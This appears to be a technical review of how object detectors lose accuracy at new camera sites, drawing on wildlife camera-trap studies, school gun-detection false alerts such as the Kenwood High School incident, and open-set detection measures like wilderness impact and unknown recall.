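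The design rules out several other explanations for the gap, because the cameras were in one region with the same species and the two test sets had a similar mix of species. More training images from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

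They also estimate that a classifier needs 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it does with 500 at familiar ones. This factor of 20 is rough, because it comes from lines that fit the data loosely (average r² of 0.26). The experiment is a mild test, because the region, species and seasons stayed the same and only the location changed.

### What 201 later studies measured

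Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 journal articles from 2020 to 2026 on software for camera-trap images. Performance fell by six to nearly seventy points when researchers tested models beyond their training data. That range mixes different tasks and measures, and the smallest and largest drops both come from models that classify animals. The table lists these two results and others from the review.

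| Model | Task | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model adapted to 15 Australian species | name | F1 of 0.964 | F1 of 0.909 |
| Six networks, 36 Canadian locations | name | 95.6% accuracy | 68.7% accuracy |
| Vision-language model, Africa to America | name | 84.8% | 16.2% |
| Insect-trap detector | detect | mAP50 of 96.1 | mAP50 of 25.8 |
| YOLOv5 system, forest to heathland | detect and name | 96% accuracy | 47% accuracy |
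| Faster R-CNN, Chernobyl Exclusion Zone | detect, name and count | 81.3% of images | 50.9% of events |

The insect detector lost 70.3 points, slightly above the published range, which Alsini took from six comparable cases. Its recall fell from 93% to 29%. The researchers who tested it in 27 grassland plots attributed the drop to different insects, plants growing into view, and their own removal of near-duplicate frames between training and test images. So part of the drop may come from an inflated original score, and the rest from the new setting.

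The Chernobyl figures are harder to compare because the study used different scoring rules for familiar and new cameras. It scored individual images at familiar cameras but whole events at new ones, where an event counted as correct only if the predicted species and number of animals were both right. Some of the 30-point difference would probably remain even if the cameras were the same.

An operator can't use these cases to predict how much accuracy a detector will lose at a new site. The losses ranged from 7 points of mAP50 for Beery's detector, in the same region, to 70 for the insect detector, in a different habitat with different species. Alsini did not pool the results because the tasks and metrics differ too much.

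The review also counts how many researchers ran such tests. In 124 of the 201 studies (62%), they tested beyond the training data in some way, and this share has shown no rising trend since 2020. But the 62% covers several designs:

| Strongest test in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Whole sites or locations held out | 61 |
| A different dataset | 39 |
| A later period held out | 15 |
| Cameras within a site held out | 9 |
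| Random split only | 61 |
| No quantitative test of generalisation | 16 |

Only 70 studies, about a third, used a held-out site or camera as their strongest test, though some of the 39 that used another dataset may have held out cameras too. Researchers had tested 42 of the 70 systems deployed in the field beyond the training data, the same share as for systems that had only processed archived images. These counts combine classifiers and detectors, so the share for detectors alone could differ.

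### Training on scraped photographs

A team that wants a detector for a new site may have no camera images, only photographs from the web. Shepley, Falzon and colleagues (2021), in *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images*, found the reverse of the pattern in the earlier sections, where Kalogeiton and colleagues found that detectors do best on the type of image they were trained on. Shepley's team trained detectors for striped hyenas, rhinoceroses and pigs on photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and trained others on camera-trap images. They tested all of them on Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap project in Tanzania that had supplied none of the training images of the animals.

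The detectors trained on web photographs had an mAP of 82.3 to 88.6 on the Serengeti images, compared with 38.5 to 66.7 for those trained on other camera traps. Each detector had only one class, so its mAP is the same as the AP for that class. The web training sets were small, with 472 hyena, 606 pig and 1,665 rhinoceros images.

Shepley and colleagues attribute the result to diversity. Five hundred photographs by different people show an animal in hundreds of places, far more than five hundred frames from a few camera traps. The researchers had also deleted near-duplicates from the web sets. Their explanation fits Beery's finding that extra images from the same cameras add little.

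Several other differences between the training sets could have contributed, however:

- The web set for rhinoceroses had 1,665 images and the camera-trap set only 333. Size can't explain the hyena result, since there the camera-trap set was larger (582 against 472).
- The Serengeti pigs are warthogs. The web search included warthogs by name, while the Australian camera-trap set contained wild boar, a different species.
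- The camera-trap images of rhinoceroses were mostly infrared and of low quality, but the test images came from daytime.
- Many tourists photograph animals in East Africa, so the web sets may contain the same kind of savanna as the test set.

The fairest comparison is between the web-trained pig detector and one trained on 559 camera-trap images from South Africa, because both training sets included warthogs and were about the same size. The web-trained detector scored 88.6 and the other scored 53.9. Diversity is a plausible explanation for the gap, although the backgrounds, distances and lighting also differed.

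The species in the training images may matter more than the background. Alsini describes a test on video of deer and pigs on the tropical island of Guam, where a classifier trained on similar-looking animals in temperate Europe was right 78% to 84% of the time. One trained on African footage with tropical backgrounds was right 39% to 67% of the time. This suggests that a team scraping images would benefit more from pictures of the right objects in many places than from pictures of other objects in a similar place.

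The main test covered only one region, with 153 to 574 images of each animal and 200 images without it. Shepley and colleagues also tested pig detection at four other locations, but used the same type of detector throughout.

They then added camera-trap images from other places to the web photographs, equal to 5% to 20% of the set, and recalculated mAP after discarding boxes below various score thresholds. The added images raised mAP by 1.8 to 3.7 points at a threshold of 0.05 and by 9.1 to 32.1 points at 0.50. The web-trained detectors had already found most of the animals but gave many of them low scores, and the added images raised those scores. A user who ran a web-trained detector at the usual threshold of 0.5 would have missed many animals that it had detected with lower scores.

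### MegaDetector and broad training data

MegaDetector takes the idea of diversity much further. It is a free detector trained on millions of images from many camera-trap projects, and it has only three classes: animal, person and vehicle. Ecologists use it to discard empty frames and then pass each detected animal to a separate classifier. Alsini found it in 52 of the 201 studies. Several teams have tested it at sites where they did no training of their own:

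| Site and type of image | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three regions of Bavaria | 352,426 | 96.0% accuracy for animals, 93.8% for people |
| A park with visitors | 159,272 | people: 99% precision, 95% recall |
| Arctic tundra, motion-triggered | 6,224 with the next row | 94.6% to 95.7% correct |
| Arctic tundra, time-lapse | | 55.7% to 61.6% correct |
| Birds on lakes, time-lapse | 142,801 | 54.6% recall at 2.5% precision |
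| Snakes in the Everglades, time-lapse | about 1.47 million | 17.1% recall at 0.6% precision |

MegaDetector had a precision of 99% and a recall of 98% on the heathland where the YOLOv5 system, trained on data from a single forest, did no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the YOLOv5 system also had to name the animals.

The poor results all come from time-lapse cameras, which take pictures at set intervals whether or not anything is near. Animals in these images are often far away. In the Arctic study, MegaDetector found animals as small as 60 pixels and as far as 222 metres away, while people found them as small as 4 pixels and as far as 2,551 metres away. Snakes were also rare in its training data. Broad training data helps with new backgrounds but evidently doesn't make up for tiny objects or kinds of animal that the data barely covers.

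*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared MegaDetector's sixth version with two regional detectors, YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The regional detectors had trained on 52,292 images, none of which came from the three countries' test collections. They drew no box with a score of at least 0.25 in about a quarter of the test images, compared with 1.6% for MegaDetector.

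Much of the gap is probably due to training data, since MegaDetector was trained on millions of images. The regional detectors also had the harder task of classifying 34 kinds of animal, and one that located an animal but couldn't classify it may have given it a score below 0.25. They processed images at 640 pixels, while MegaDetector used 1,280. YOLOv10x did even worse at 1,280, but it had been trained at 640. MegaDetector's training set may also have included some of these public collections. Two groups in Kenya were using YOLO26x on live cameras at the time, and one had connected its elephant alerts to a valve on a water supply.

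A low miss rate can come with many false alarms. The African test sampled only images with a labelled animal, so it couldn't measure them. In the UK study, the same version of MegaDetector found about 97% of the annotated animals, compared with 84% for a smaller detector that Fergus had fine-tuned. An earlier MegaDetector had drafted the annotations, which may favour its successor. But with MegaDetector, the system also reported an animal in 848 of the 2,857 images that reviewers had marked empty, or 30%. In a sample of 48 of these 848, at least five contained an animal that the reviewers had missed, but most of the boxes were on background.

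Fergus tried to reduce these errors by raising the detector threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, a value chosen using validation images from the training archive. This removed some false alarms on the MammalWeb images, but the system's average recall across species fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

### Local fine-tuning

If a detector does badly at a new site, the operator can label some local images and continue its training on them. In the UK study, Fergus instead left MegaDetector unchanged and fine-tuned only the classifier, DeepFaune, on 42,719 crops of UK animals. The test images came from MammalWeb, where about half of the contributors also had pictures in the training archive. Both collections covered many UK sites, so the study adapted the classifier to a region rather than to one camera.

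The main benefit of the UK version was more specific labels. DeepFaune has one class for all squirrels, but British conservationists need to tell native red squirrels from invasive grey ones. When only the exact species counted, the UK version was right on 88.8% of images and the newest DeepFaune on 56.5%. When Fergus also accepted DeepFaune's broader names, DeepFaune scored 91.4% and the UK version 88.8%. Fine-tuning the newest DeepFaune in the same way raised the UK score to 90.6%, still slightly below DeepFaune itself. On a stricter set of 1,850 images from contributors with no known overlap, the three models did not differ significantly.

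More training images from the same archive made little difference. Accuracy on the main MammalWeb set was 88.7% with a tenth of the crops (about 150 per class) and 87.9% with all of them. On the stricter set, it was 90.0% and 90.3%. The system reported animals in the same 848 empty images after the classifier changed, because MegaDetector makes these errors and the classifier has no class for empty images. A team with a false-alarm problem would need to retrain the detector or filter its output.

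Tuning to a particular site can bring much larger gains, as several examples in Alsini show. One system identified bats in caves with 97% to 98% accuracy at new sites where the camera was close and nearly face-on, but with only 18% to 91% accuracy at sites with unusual camera positions. After the researchers retrained its detector with 500 local annotations, accuracy was above 95% at all six new sites. A filter for empty sequences fell to 42% accuracy at a camera in a windy location and recovered to 95% after one round of local labelling.

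These recoveries have drawbacks. When researchers fine-tuned MegaDetector on the snake images, false positives rose tenfold. Shepley and colleagues found that adding images from the test site raised mAP, by 3.7 to 18.2 points when they added a small number, but also produced more false positives. Once a camera has supplied training images, its later scores benefit from the familiar background, so they describe only that camera. The operator needs to test on images from days after the training images were taken and, if the same detector will also run on other cameras, to keep those cameras out of training entirely.

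### Change over time at one camera

A fixed camera's view also changes with the seasons, as plants grow and as the lens gets dirty. Beery and colleagues found that dividing their images at a single date made the test harder, because the vegetation and the mix of species had changed. They alternated training and test days to avoid this effect, so their score for familiar locations applies to days close to the training days, and performance six months later could be worse.

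There is much less evidence about later periods than about new places. Only 15 of the 201 studies in Alsini's review had a later period as their strongest test. In one of them, a classifier decided whether an animal was present at watering points in Texas. A daytime model from 2017 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%. On 2019 images from the same sites, sensitivity fell to 81.4% and specificity to 77.7%, so the false-alarm rate on empty images rose from 4% to 22%. Retraining when the software detected a change raised both sensitivity and specificity to a reported 100%, so the test was probably easy or small.

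A camera's condition can deteriorate faster than the seasons change. In a network of underwater cameras, marine growth on the housings reduced image quality and accuracy within one to two months, and the researchers used only the first month of predictions. Spiders, dust or a knocked bracket could have a similar effect on a car park camera.

### How far this carries over to city video

Beery and colleagues name security cameras in new buildings as another case of the same problem, though they tested only wildlife images. A street camera may take 25 frames a second, while a camera trap takes a few each time an animal visits, so testing on cameras left out of training is at least as necessary in a city.

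The size of the losses is less likely to carry over to city cameras. People and cars are far more common in training data than bobcats or beetles, and they are usually less camouflaged. But city scenes are crowded, the cameras hang high above the street, and the background contains posters, mannequins and parked vehicles. The bat study shows how much an unusual camera angle can matter even when the objects are familiar.

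The closest evidence from wildlife studies is MegaDetector's accuracy for people. It averaged 93.8% across the three Bavarian regions, but ranged from 52% to 97.9% between sites within one region. An operator who knew only the average could easily have had a site with much lower accuracy, so results for each camera are useful.

Surveillance video also resembles time-lapse more than motion-triggered pictures, since the camera records whether or not anyone is near, and MegaDetector did worst on time-lapse. Continuous recording also repeats errors. In one study in Alsini's review, researchers ran an insect tracker on a fixed camera for 98 days and had to discard 87% of the raw detections because they were false boxes that stayed in one place. If a detector on a street camera misclassifies a bollard as a person, it could produce a false box in every frame all night.

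## Incident reports: gun detection on school cameras

False detections do more harm when an alert can bring armed police. Several American companies sell software that scans video from a school's existing security cameras for guns. These products have had few independent tests, so much of the public evidence about them comes from individual incidents.

The best-documented deployment is in Baltimore County, Maryland. In 2023 the school district bought Gun Detect, from the Virginia company Omnilert, for its 7,000 cameras. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) called this the largest deployment of its kind in the country. When the software flags a possible gun, Omnilert's staff look at the image and either discard it or forward it as an alert. The district's safety staff then cancel or validate the alert, and notify the police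 only if they validate it.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while waiting with three friends for a ride home. The software flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun. Most of the times below come from a joint statement by the police and Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the students later filed, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

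| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers to the school (according to the lawsuit) |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

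Officers drew their guns, handcuffed the student and searched him, but found no weapon. The lawsuit says they also handcuffed and searched his friends.

The detector failed first. In November 2025, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported that the position and angle of the student's hand, rather than the bag alone, had triggered the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way he held it. Both are after-the-fact explanations of a single image. Testing them would require changing one factor at a time and running the detector again.

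The lawsuit alleges that the software gave the detection a 90% probability of being a gun. One error at that score doesn't prove poor calibration, because a well-calibrated detector would be wrong about one time in ten at that score. Checking calibration would require the outcomes of all alerts that scored about 90%.

Human review had mixed results. Omnilert's staff reviewed the image and forwarded it, but the district's reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes. A company spokesperson maintained in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that the object still looked like a gun to most people. The student, who had seen the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

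The police came because the principal hadn't noticed that the alert had been cancelled. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the video, and the Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. A more precise detector might not have raised this alert, but officers could still have gone to a school on another day because of a cancelled alert. Fifteen people had received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

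The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They also allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. They want damages and a court order that stops the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on these allegations.

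The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit, though the police had said earlier that the officers responded appropriately to the information they had. In a statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. It also said that the system sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Omnilert therefore accepts more false alerts to miss fewer guns, which usually means a low operating threshold. That can be a sensible choice, but it makes the school's safety depend heavily on the people who review the alerts.

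### A clarinet in Florida and an unseen gun in Nashville

Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. ZeroEyes analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police, and Jacobs concludes that this step apparently failed. The principal asked parents to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student had held the clarinet like one. A reviewer who sees the same pose in the same frame may make the same mistake as the software, so the reviewer's errors are not independent of the detector's.

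The Omnilert software at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, raised no alert during a shooting on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another, and then killed himself. Omnilert told Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*) that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running gun detection. There were cameras at the location, and the company has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every eligible camera.

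No mAP score could have revealed this problem. Annotators can only draw boxes around guns that appear in the test images, so a gun that no camera records never counts as a miss. Even a carefully labelled sample of the school's own video would have left it out. If $c$ is the chance that an active camera has a clear view of the gun and $r$ is the detector's recall when it does, then

$$P(\text{detection}) = c \times r$$

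If $c$ is 40% and $r$ is 95%, the system detects 38% of guns. A perfect detector would raise this only to 40%, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 76%.

The Antioch gunman fired all ten shots within 17 seconds. The district's review of the Kenwood alert took a minute or two, which would have been too slow at Antioch even if a camera had recorded the first shot. Undark reports a claim that such systems can detect a gun, have a person confirm it and alert the police in less than five seconds.

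In May 2026, a student whom the gunman wounded sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the complaint alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection. No court has established these claims either. If a camera did have a clear view of the gun, the failure was due to the detector as well as the camera coverage.

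### How false alerts add up

A false-alert rate that seems negligible for one camera can be a daily problem for a school district. As an illustration, suppose each camera causes one false alert in 1,000 days. A shop with one camera would have a false alert about once every three years. A district with 7,000 cameras would have

$$7{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 7 \text{ false alerts per day}$$

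or more than 2,500 a year. If only one in 1,000 of them got past the reviewers, armed police would still respond to a false alert two or three times a year.

A short trial could easily miss the problem. The district has 7,000 cameras in 165 schools, an average of about 42 per school. At the same rate per camera, a one-week trial at an average school has about a 75% chance of producing no false alerts. An ordinary image test set is even less informative because it is so small. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images, whereas 7,000 cameras supply about 600 million frames a day if the software checks one frame per second. Seven false alerts a day is then one in about 86 million frames.

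The calculation assumes the same false alert rate for every camera, but false alerts may come mostly from a few of them, such as one that faces the door of a music room. Turning on detection for more cameras, as Omnilert recommended after Antioch, makes it more likely that a gun will appear on one of them but also adds false alerts. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras in the district rather than 7,000, and at the assumed rate those would produce 9.5 false alerts a day.

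Matthews reports, from the Inspector General's report, that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as the Inspector General's finding. But an alert that doesn't require the police isn't always a detector error. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The exact share of false alerts is unknown, but most would probably be false even with a good detector because real guns in schools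 are rare. Precision falls for the same reason when most frames are empty.

The Baltimore Banner reported that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts. If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 over two years, on 7,000 to 9,500 cameras, each camera caused an alert roughly once every 500 to 3,500 days on average. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be within this range. If he meant alerts that reached the district, the software would have flagged about 300 objects a day before Omnilert's staff reviewed them.

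### What the companies publish

To predict these numbers before signing a contract, a district would need the vendor's recall and false-alert rate under conditions like its own. The companies' public statements include little of this information. In a press release about another Maryland district, Omnilert calls its product "the most effective system available today" and describes a three-step verification process, but gives no error rates. It also offers an online demonstration in which people hold a real or toy gun in front of their own webcam, where a gun is much easier to detect than near someone's hip across a car park at dusk.

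ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. This count shows that the system can find guns, but it does not show how many it missed or how many harmless objects it flagged. Jacobs reports that the company has released little public data on accuracy or false positives. The Florida district, which pays $250,000 for its subscription, declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

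Public bodies have only partly filled the gap. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, is studying weapon detection in the state's schools, but according to its *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the published reports will omit specific information about individual schools and districts, which state law protects. In a 2024 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, barred Evolv, which makes AI scanners for school entrances, from making unsupported claims about its products. The settlement applies only to Evolv, whose technology differs from gun detection on cameras. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied visual gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

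### Why incidents don't give an error rate

The Kenwood case proves that a detector can mistake a student with a snack for a gunman and that the mistake can get past a vendor's reviewers. One case can't establish how often this happens, because a rate also needs a denominator, such as the total number of days of operation added up across all cameras. If newspapers reported three false alarms from a vendor with 60,000 cameras and one from a vendor with 5,000, the first vendor would have more reported incidents, but the second would have four times as many per camera.

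News reports are also a biased sample of errors. A false alert that a reviewer cancels in two minutes rarely becomes public, unlike one that brings police to a school, where there are witnesses and body-camera footage. Misses are even harder to notice because they produce no alert to investigate. If a student carries a gun past a camera undetected, the miss may come to light only if someone searches the student or the student fires the gun. Collected incidents therefore tend to make false alarms look more common, relative to misses, than they are.

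Even a complete log of alerts would omit the guns that the detector missed. A school could estimate how often the detector misses guns by having staff carry replicas past its cameras a known number of times while the school is closed, and counting the alerts. The estimate would apply only to the poses, distances and lighting tested.

The evidence on racial bias is also incomplete. The students in the Kenwood case are Black, and the family of the student with the Doritos believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race as an input. ZeroEyes similarly told Undark that its system poses no risk of bias because it doesn't use facial recognition. But a detector that doesn't receive race as an input can still make more errors for some groups, for example if a dark object is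 harder to distinguish from a dark hand. A single incident can't settle the question either, because that would take false-alert rates for different groups of students under similar conditions.

Incidents also give little evidence of why a detector failed. Without the training images, nobody outside Omnilert can tell whether the Kenwood error came from a shift, such as evening light missing from the training data, or whether the detector makes the same mistake on familiar images. The cases are more useful for designing tests. A vendor could film people holding crisp packets and musical instruments in many positions, run the detector on the videos and publish how often it raises an alert.

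## Tests with objects the detector was never taught

An unknown object is one whose class the detector was not trained to name. The detector can either give it a label from its own list, as when a gun detector labels a crisp packet "gun", or draw no box around it. A wrong label is always an error. A gun detector should draw no box around a crisp packet, but a warehouse robot that detects only people and forklifts could hit a fallen ladder it has ignored.

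### Why ordinary test sets barely measure these errors

In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) took detectors trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and ran them on photographs of other objects. Faster R-CNN labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96, too high for any reasonable operating threshold to remove the box. RetinaNet also labelled it "cow", with a score of 0.77.

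The usual benchmarks contain few objects that the detector was never taught, because their makers chose the images for the known classes. Annotators draw no boxes around those that appear by accident. If a detector ignores one, its mAP doesn't change. If it gives one a known label, the evaluation program counts a false positive, but Dhamija and colleagues point out that the program doesn't distinguish this error from a false box on background texture. They conclude that standard tests overestimate how well detectors work in the real world.

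Training gives a detector some protection against unfamiliar objects, because the training photographs also contain unlabelled objects, which it learns to treat as background. But no training set can include every kind of object, and Dhamija and colleagues find weaknesses in each of the common designs. Faster R-CNN has an extra "background" class, which it can learn only from the backgrounds in its training images. RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so an unfamiliar object can get a high score for one of them. YOLO detectors first estimate whether a region contains a known object, but this "objectness" score is also high for many unknown objects.

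Adding images of unknown objects to a test set can show whether a detector mistakes them for objects it knows. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) tested a standard Faster R-CNN on VOC images, then added an equal number of COCO images containing unknown objects. The detector's mAP50 fell from 81.9 to 77.1. This drop shows that the added images caused false detections, but it doesn't measure how many there were or how many unknown objects the detector ignored.

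### Wilderness impact, open-set error and unknown recall

Dhamija and colleagues therefore proposed a new measure, wilderness impact (WI), which is based on the loss of precision:

$$WI = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1$$

Here $P_K$ is the precision on a test set with only known objects, and $P_{K \cup U}$ is the precision after the evaluator adds images of unknown ones. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on the original images and 80 are correct, so its precision is 0.80. It then draws 20 boxes on the added images, and all of them are false. Precision falls to 80/120, or 0.667, and WI is 0.80/0.667 − 1 = 0.20. A detector that drew no boxes on unknown objects would have a WI of 0.

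*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. WI is the number of unknown objects given a known label divided by the number of detections on the known-object test, which is 20/100 in the example. The numerator, 20, is the absolute open-set error (A-OSE).

Both numbers depend on how many unknown objects the evaluator adds. With twice as many images of the same kind, the same detector would draw about 40 false boxes, and its WI would double to 0.40. A worse detector can also get a better WI. If another detector draws 160 boxes on the original images, of which 80 are correct, and 20 false boxes on the added ones, its WI is 20/160, or 0.125.

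In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) divide the open-set error by the number of labelled unknown objects so that results from different test sets can be compared. They call the result normalised open-set error. If the open-set error is 20 and the added images contain 200 labelled unknown objects, the normalised error is 20/200, or 10%.

Neither WI nor A-OSE counts objects that the detector ignores. For that, researchers use unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that a detector finds and labels "unknown". An ordinary detector has no such label, so its unknown recall is zero, but some newer designs include one. Suppose such a detector responds to the 200 unknown objects as follows:

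| Response to the object | Objects | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it a known label | 20 | Normalised open-set error of 10% |
| Labels it "unknown" | 30 | Unknown recall of 15% |
| Draws no box | 150 | None of its own |

Unknown recall is easy to inflate because it doesn't count wrong "unknown" boxes. A detector that drew thousands of them over walls and floors would find nearly all of the 200 objects. *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) calls the measure inherently flawed for this reason. Unknown precision, the share of "unknown" boxes that contain an unknown object, would be low for such a detector.

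### The open-world protocol

When a detector flags an unknown object, its operator may want to teach it the new class. Joseph and colleagues designed a protocol that tests both the flagging and the learning. It starts with a detector trained on the 20 VOC classes and treats the other 60 COCO classes as unknown. The evaluator then supplies training labels for 20 more classes, tests again with the remaining 40 as unknown, and continues until the detector has learned all 80. At each stage, the evaluator measures WI at the threshold where recall is 0.8, records the A-OSE, and calculates mAP50 for the old and new classes.

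Their own detector, ORE, is a modified Faster R-CNN. They chose that design because Dhamija's team had found that it handled unknown objects better than RetinaNet or YOLO. During training, ORE takes the regions that score highest as possible objects but don't overlap any labelled one, and treats them as examples of "unknown". It also learns to keep the internal features of each class close together and away from those of other classes. The table shows the results after the first 20 classes. The "oracle" is a Faster R-CNN that had labels for the unknown classes too.

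| Detector | WI | A-OSE | mAP50, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.070 | 13,396 | 56.2 |
| ORE | 0.022 | 8,234 | 56.3 |
| Oracle | 0.020 | 7,080 | 57.8 |

Faster R-CNN and ORE have nearly the same mAP50, 56.2 and 56.3, but their WI differs threefold. For every 100 detections on known objects, unknown objects added about seven false boxes for Faster R-CNN and two for ORE.

When Faster R-CNN was trained on the next 20 classes alone, its mAP50 on the original 20 fell from 56.2 to 4.1. Fine-tuning it on a small stored set with at least 50 examples of every class raised this to 51.1, and ORE reached 52.4 with the same method. A team that adds a class such as "mobility scooter" to a detector should therefore keep some old training images and retest the old classes.

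The protocol tests separately whether a detector can flag unknown objects and whether it can learn new classes. The evaluator supplies labels for whole groups of COCO classes whether or not the detector flagged those objects, so a detector can do well at learning even if its "unknown" boxes would have been useless to a person labeling them.

To separate known from unknown objects, ORE also needs a validation set in which people have labelled both. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that ORE continued to train on this set. Without that training, mAP50 on the known classes fell from 58.5 to 54.0, and the detector labelled many known objects "unknown". A team preparing for a new camera has no labelled examples of the unfamiliar objects that will appear there.

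Hosoya and colleagues also object to the measures. WI and A-OSE count unknown objects that get a known label but not known objects that get the label "unknown", so a detector can improve its scores on both by using "unknown" too often. Each measure is also computed at only one score threshold. The published A-OSE values count every box with a score of at least 0.05, far below the threshold most operators would use, and the ranking of methods changes with the threshold.

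### What counts as an unknown object

More fundamentally, nobody has defined "object" for these tests. Hosoya and colleagues ask whether a detector that has learned "car" should also flag the car's wheels, mirrors and headlights. COCO's annotators labelled 80 classes and left everything else unmarked, so a correct detection of a traffic cone may be counted as a false positive.

Researchers have tried to fix this with more complete labels. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) re-annotated an existing test set, COCO-Mixed, and labelled more than four times as many unknown objects, including traffic cones that the earlier annotators had missed. A detector that found the same objects in both versions could have very different unknown recall because the denominator changed. The paper also argues for removing images with no clearly right answer, such as a bowl of soup where the vegetables may or may not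 be separate objects. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) avoided the gaps in COCO by reorganising GraspNet-1Billion, a dataset with complete annotations.

Hosoya and colleagues instead narrow the task to finding unknown types of object within a known category. For example, a detector trained on some animals should flag other animals and ignore everything else. Annotators can then label every target, so the evaluator can calculate AP for the unknown class as for any other. One of their tests imitates a move to a new region. They sorted 400 types of traffic sign into groups that tend to appear in the same photographs, trained detectors on the largest group (230 types) and treated the rest as unknown.

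In one comparison, ORE and two other specialised methods were tested against a simple baseline, a normally trained detector that labels a box "unknown" if its class scores are too uncertain. The specialised methods detected unknown objects about as well as the baseline or worse, although they had done well on WI and A-OSE in earlier papers. None was good enough for practical use. The detectors date from 2022 or earlier, but the result is a reason to distrust a low WI reported without an AP for unknown objects.

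*Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* applies a similar idea to five datasets from real applications. It treats the more common half of each dataset's classes as known and the rarer half as unknown, and reports mAP on the rarer half. An operator could copy this by listing the objects that matter at a site, such as a ladder, a pallet or a mobility scooter, and testing only those. The test would not measure how well the detector finds objects missing from the list.

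### Tests of rejection and their faults

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a filter that rejects boxes with low familiarity scores. A box's score can come from the detector's class scores or from the distance between the detector's internal features for that box and those for the training images. The evaluator sets the cut-off so that 95% of the boxes on familiar images pass. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of boxes on unfamiliar images that also pass.

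Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on familiar images, and 950 of them pass the cut-off. It also draws 400 boxes on images without known objects, and 120 of these pass the same cut-off. The FPR95 is then 120/400, or 30%. Researchers usually report it with the AUROC, the chance that a random box from the familiar images has a higher familiarity score than a random box from the images without known objects. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

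Most papers on these filters use the same benchmark. Its familiar images come from VOC or the driving dataset BDD100K, and its unfamiliar images come from COCO and Open Images, another large collection. Every box on an unfamiliar image counts as wrong, because these images are supposed to contain no known objects. In 2025 two teams found that some of them do contain known objects.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 13% of the objects detected in the "unknown" images belonged to known classes, such as cars. Montoya and colleagues found people and parts of people, and dining tables, a VOC class, in pictures where annotators had labelled only the cutlery and food. The benchmark counted an error when a detector correctly boxed one of these cars or tables and the filter let it through.

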